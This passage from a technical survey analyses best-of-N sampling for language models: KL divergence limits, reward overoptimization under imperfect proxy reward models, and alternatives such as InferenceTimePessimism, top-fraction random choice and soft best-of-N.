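Real language models choose each token based on the preceding ones. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to Markov chains, in which the next token depends on a fixed number of previous tokens. They assume that the reward is a sum of terms, each depending on two successive states of the chain. They also assume that the chain can get from any state to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period.

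Their proof follows the same identity, but the normalising constant Z is no longer a product of identical factors. It grows like λ_β^m instead, where λ_β is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries P_ij·exp(β·r_ij), P_ij being the probability of moving from state i to state j. The best reward per token among exp(mδ) samples converges to a limit s_δ, and the divergence per token converges to

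δ − β·s_δ + log λ_β,

which they show to be zero.

This makes the assumption about the language model much more realistic, since a model with a finite context window is a Markov chain. The assumption about the reward remains restrictive. A penalty for repeating a word fits it, but a reward model that scores an argument's coherence does not, because coherence is not a sum over short stretches of text.

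### What the limit implies for practical N

Both theorems concern divergence per token, so the total can still grow with the number of tokens, m. Neither paper estimates the total, but a rough calculation suggests that it grows like ½·log m. Best-of-N with random tie-breaking and the tilted policy each multiply the probabilities of all responses with the same total reward by the same factor, so they differ only in how that total is distributed. Under the tilted policy, the total reward of m independent tokens varies on a scale of √m. Under best-of-N, it is the maximum of exp(mδ) draws, and its variation stays on a constant scale as m grows. The KL divergence of a distribution concentrated in a window of constant width from one of width √m is about log √m = ½·log m nats.

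This estimate agrees with the result for normally distributed scores, where the divergence between the two policies is about ½·log(log N) − 0.31 for large N. Substituting log N = mδ turns the first term into ½·log m plus a constant. For log N = 100, the divergence is about 2 nats. This is small compared with the 100 nats separating either policy from the reference model, but the two policies do not become the same distribution.

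The theorems also require too many samples to apply in practice. For a response of 1,000 tokens and δ = 0.1 nats per token, N is e^100, or about 3 × 10^43. With N = 1,000 and the same length, δ is only 0.007. If N stays fixed while responses get longer, divergence per token goes to zero only because a few nats are divided among more tokens.

The good results reported for best-of-N come from N below about 1,000, and the finite-N calculations explain them better. For win rate, best-of-N is within 0.023 nats of optimal at every N when scores do not tie, with no assumption about tokens or length. For average reward, the result depends on how the scores are distributed. A sum of many independent token scores is approximately normal, so even in the setting of Yang and colleagues, best-of-N with long responses and practical N achieves a little over 90% of the possible gain.

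## What is guaranteed when the reward model is imperfect

The optimality results so far evaluate best-of-N with the same score it uses to select responses. That score is usually a *proxy reward*, a learned estimate of the *true reward* we care about, and a response may score highly because of an error in the estimate.

Suppose that 99% of a reference model's responses have a true reward of 0.5 and the other 1% are worthless, with a true reward of 0. The reward model scores the ordinary responses correctly but gives the worthless ones 0.51. A single sample has an average true reward of 0.495. Best-of-100 returns a worthless response whenever the candidates include one, which happens 63% of the time, so its average true reward is 0.18. Any guarantee about true reward therefore needs an assumption about the reward model's errors.

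### A ceiling on the gain

Mroueh, joined by Apoorva Nitsure in the published version, proves a ceiling that applies to any reward with thin enough tails under the reference model. Let r̄ be the reference model's average reward. The reward is *sub-Gaussian* with scale σ if, for every number λ,

log E_ref[ exp(λ(r − r̄)) ] ≤ λ²σ²/2.

A normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets this condition with equality. Every policy π then satisfies

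E_π r − r̄ ≤ σ·√(2·KL(π ‖ π_ref)).

The proof starts from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, by which E_π h ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref[e^h] for any function h. Setting h = λ(r − r̄) shows that λ times the gain is at most KL + λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ and choosing λ = √(2·KL)/σ bounds the gain by σ√(2·KL).

For best-of-N we can insert the standard formula, since it is never below the true divergence. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses an older limit on the best of N standard normal scores, √(2·log N), which *From Curiosity to Caution* notes is exact in the limit of large N. The new ceiling is much closer at practical N:

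| N | Exact expected maximum | Ceiling from KL | √(2·log N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.67 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 2.35 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 3.72 |

For normally distributed scores, the upper bound on the gain is the tilted policy's gain from the previous section. Rewards with somewhat heavier tails allow an extra gain proportional to the KL divergence itself.

The tails of the true reward are hard to measure, unlike those of the proxy, so Mroueh assumes that the proxy is within ε of the true reward on every response. The true gain of best-of-N then differs from the proxy gain by at most 2ε times the total variation distance. At N = 4 that distance is at most 0.47, so if ε is 0.1, the two gains differ by less than 0.1. The assumption is strong because a single badly misjudged response makes ε large, however rare that response is.

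### Why true reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues had already measured what happens with learned reward models. Human labels for so many responses would have been too expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement. Its verdicts on 100,000 pairs of responses provided the data for smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true reward follows

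R = d·(α − β·d), with d = √KL,

where α and β are fitted constants. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that value, or four times the KL divergence. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. Using a larger language model to write the responses hardly moved the peak.

Random noise in the scores does not by itself explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are both normally distributed, the true reward rises on average by a fixed fraction of any rise in the proxy. Selection then has diminishing returns but does not lower the true reward on average.

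Noise with heavy tails is more dangerous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. For such rewards, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, so a limit on KL divergence offers no protection. Suppose the proxy exceeds t with probability t^−3. A policy that moves 1% of its probability to responses scoring above 1,000 raises the average by 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Moving a hundred-thousandth of its probability to responses scoring above a million gives the same rise with only 0.0003 nats. If the true reward is sub-Gaussian, it can rise by at most 0.024σ at that divergence, so nearly all of the proxy's gain is error.

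Heavy tails still affect best-of-N, although it cannot single out such policies. If scores do not tie, the winner is a random draw from all responses that score higher than the runner-up, given the runner-up's score. Best-of-N is thus a threshold rule whose threshold is random and rises with N. Kwa and colleagues analyse fixed thresholds, assuming that the error is independent of the true reward. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, the average true reward above the threshold returns to the reference model's average as the threshold rises. The average true reward under best-of-N must therefore also return to that level as N grows. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit.

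The scores from real reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the language model and gain less than 0.03 in reward.

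Kwa and colleagues suspect that true reward fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues because the proxy's errors depended on response quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true reward is standard normal. The proxy adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1, and is exact for all others. Very high scores then almost always come from mediocre responses that received large positive noise. They say that true reward approaches 0 as selection gets stronger, but it approaches 1, because among the mediocre responses, those with true reward near 1 need the least noise to reach a high score. If the noise instead affected responses between −2 and −1, true reward would approach −1, which is worse than the average of 0 without selection.

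### Judging by expected true reward

Theorists disagree about whether best-of-N makes the best possible use of an imperfect reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, answer that in general it does not. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and R and that the reward model has a small mean squared error on the reference model's responses:

ε² = E_ref[ (proxy − true)² ].

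The *regret* of best-of-N is how far its average true reward falls below that of some better policy π*. How hard it is to compete with π* depends on its *coverage*, C = E_{π*}[ π*(y)/π_ref(y) ]. If π* is the reference model conditioned on a favoured set of responses, and the reference model hits that set with probability p, then C = 1/p.

Once N is somewhat larger than C, the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

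R·C·log(R/ε)/N + √N·ε.

The first term falls with N because a larger batch is more likely to contain good responses. The second rises because best-of-N makes some responses up to N times likelier. The mean squared error over selected responses can therefore be as large as N·ε², which allows an average error of √N·ε. (The χ² bound from earlier improves this to about √(N/2)·ε.)

The second term is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues prove this by placing the errors on responses so rare that best-of-N is likely to sample them only when N is large. In a version of the opening example, the worthless responses have probability 1/N and the reward model overrates each by √N·ε. The mean squared error is still ε², but best-of-N returns one of them about 63% of the time, so it loses about 0.63·√N·ε.

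With R and C near 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the two terms balance at N ≈ ε^(−2/3), where the regret is about ε^(2/3). For ε = 0.01, N is about 22 and the regret about 0.05. Huang and colleagues show that no choice of N improves on this rate in general. With few samples, no method has enough information to compete with π*, and as N grows, best-of-N too often selects responses that the reward model overrates. The lower bound on regret that applies to every method is smaller, at ¼·√C·ε, which is on the order of 0.01 in this example.

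Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, comes within a constant factor of that limit. It penalises χ² divergence instead of KL divergence, and aims for the policy

π(y) = π_ref(y)·max(0, (proxy(y) − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. Likelihood grows only linearly with the score, and a larger β makes the policy more cautious. The algorithm estimates λ from N samples, then accepts or rejects candidates with probability proportional to the factor after π_ref(y). Choosing β near ε/√C gives a regret of order √C·ε. For a fixed β, the guarantee holds however large N becomes. The method needs about 1/ε samples, or 100 in the example where best-of-N uses 22.

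Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics, harder mathematics and exam questions, with four reward models. When the small language model Phi-3-Mini answered the school problems and the weakest reward model scored the answers, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy slightly more, by 13.1% against 12.4%. Across all twelve combinations with Phi-3-Mini, InferenceTimePessimism had the higher average in eight, often by less than the margin of error. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose its best β but fixed N at 8,192.

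They offer another reason for the small differences. Answers to these questions are either right or wrong, so the best policy makes every right answer more likely by the same factor. When some good policy raises no answer's probability by more than a moderate factor over the base model, best-of-N with a well-chosen N has regret proportional to ε, up to a logarithmic factor. Their argument against best-of-N therefore applies to graded rewards, which these experiments did not test.

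### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block question both the assumption and the objective. People usually train reward models on comparisons between responses, which don't determine the scale of the scores, but mean squared error depends on that scale. They therefore measure error by ε_pw, the probability that the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two responses from the reference model is better, where a disagreement over whether the two tie counts as half. They judge a policy by its true win rate against the reference model.

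Coverage also takes a different form. For a limit M on the likelihood ratio, let

𝓔_M = E_ref[ max(0, π*(y)/π_ref(y) − M) ],

which is the part of π*'s probability that exceeds M times the reference probability. With N = M·log(1/ε_pw), the proof sketched by Sriraman and Block shows that best-of-N falls short of π*'s win rate by at most a constant times

M·ε_pw·log(1/ε_pw) + 𝓔_M.

Their formal statement has an extra logarithm in the first term, which the proof does not need. They also prove that every method must, in some cases, fall short by at least a constant times the smallest value of M·ε_pw + 𝓔_M over all M. They construct such a case by raising the true reward of a set of responses with total probability at most ε_pw. The proxy contains no information about where this set is, so they can choose one to which a given method assigns little probability and π* assigns much more. The two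 bounds match up to a logarithm, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal for win rate.

This does not contradict Huang and colleagues, because either error measure can be large while the other is small. Rescaling the scores can make the mean squared error huge while ε_pw stays at zero. Conversely, if many responses have almost identical true rewards, tiny random errors scramble their order. The two objectives, expected reward and win rate, also differ. A response that occurs once in a thousand samples may be worth far more than the rest, so missing it can greatly reduce expected reward. Missing it can hardly affect the win rate, because a response at the 99th percentile already beats 99% of the responses it is compared with. With pass/fail rewards, the win rate is one half plus half the improvement in the pass rate, so the two objectives coincide. In that case, both papers find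 that a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal.

Both also find that too large an N does harm. Sriraman and Block propose a simple remedy, which is to draw N candidates and return a random one from the top 1/M of them. For N = 64 and M = 8, that means choosing at random among the best eight. The shortfall is at most a constant times

𝓔_M + M·ε_pw + 1/N,

which does not get worse as N grows. More samples only locate the top 1/M more precisely, and M still needs tuning.

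With many samples, this rule becomes the score threshold from the previous section, which needs more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same proxy win rate but is safer against ranking errors. For example, the threshold with M = 8 and best-of-15 both reach a proxy win rate of 0.9375. The threshold has the higher KL divergence, 2.08 nats against 1.77, but it makes no response more than 8 times likelier, while best-of-15 can make one up to 15 times likelier. A lower KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller loss from the reward model's mistakes.

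### How much the win-rate bound promises

The theorems hide constants, but one step of Sriraman and Block's proof gives usable numbers. Since best-of-N makes no response more than N times likelier, its true and proxy win rates differ by at most N·ε_pw. If proxy scores do not tie, the true win rate is therefore at least

N/(N+1) − N·ε_pw.

If a reward model misranks 1% of pairs, then N·ε_pw = 0.16 at N = 16, and the bound guarantees a true win rate of at least 0.78. The best guarantee for this reward model is 0.81, at N = 9. If the reward model misranks 20% of pairs, N·ε_pw exceeds 1 once N is above 5, and the bound gives no information. The bound guarantees an improvement over the reference model only if the reward model misranks fewer than one pair in twelve.

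Best-of-N can still work when the guarantee fails, because the bound allows for errors concentrated among the responses the reward model scores highest. Suppose a reward model ranks everything correctly, except that it places the worst 0.5% of responses at the top. It misranks about 1% of pairs. Best-of-16 then has a true win rate of 0.87, above the guaranteed 0.78. Best-of-200 has a true win rate of 0.37, worse than a single sample, while its proxy win rate is 0.995. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform at large N.

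### Choosing among the candidates at random

Soft best-of-N, the random choice with weights exp(β·score) from the previous section, limits the damage differently. At β = 0 it is equivalent to sampling once, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. For scores between 0 and R, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that its KL divergence from the reference model is at most

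log( N / (1 + (N−1)·e^(−βR)) ).

For N = 16, R = 1 and β = 2, the bound is 1.66 nats. As β grows, it approaches log N, so for the hard maximum it is weaker than the standard formula.

They also bound the regret relative to always giving a response with the highest true reward. Let e be the reward model's largest error on any response, and let C_proxy and C_true be one over the reference probability of the top responses by each reward. For ordinary best-of-N with unlimited samples, their bound is

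e·(√C_proxy + √C_true).

Soft best-of-N replaces e with a smaller quantity e_β, which lies between the root mean squared error and the largest error, and which gives rare errors less weight when β is small. In return, the bound gains a term log(C_true)/β for failing to pick the best candidate every time. The soft bound is lower when

log(C_true)/β < (e − e_β)·(√C_proxy + √C_true).

The paper compares squared errors here, which is a safe substitute only if e + e_β is at most 1. Softening looks most useful when the largest errors are rare and much bigger than the typical error.

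However, this condition compares two upper bounds, and the one for ordinary best-of-N is loose. With unlimited samples, the regret of best-of-N is at most 2e, because the reward model overrates the selected response by at most e and underrates the truly best one by at most e. The published bound is always at least 2e, and for long text it is far larger, since a top response with probability 4 × 10^−20 makes √C about 5 billion.

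The experiment by Aminian and colleagues is better evidence for softening. They sampled a 1-billion-parameter language model's responses to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and used another language model to judge true quality. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N, and softening reduced the decline.

Softening works in the opening example because the worthless responses have a score advantage of only 0.01. With β = 10 and many samples, that advantage hardly affects the weights, so soft best-of-N returns a worthless response only 1.1% of the time. If the reward model had scored those responses at 1 instead of 0.51, soft best-of-N would return one 60% of the time. Lowering β to 2 would cut that to 2.7%, but would also weaken the preference for responses that deserve their high scores.
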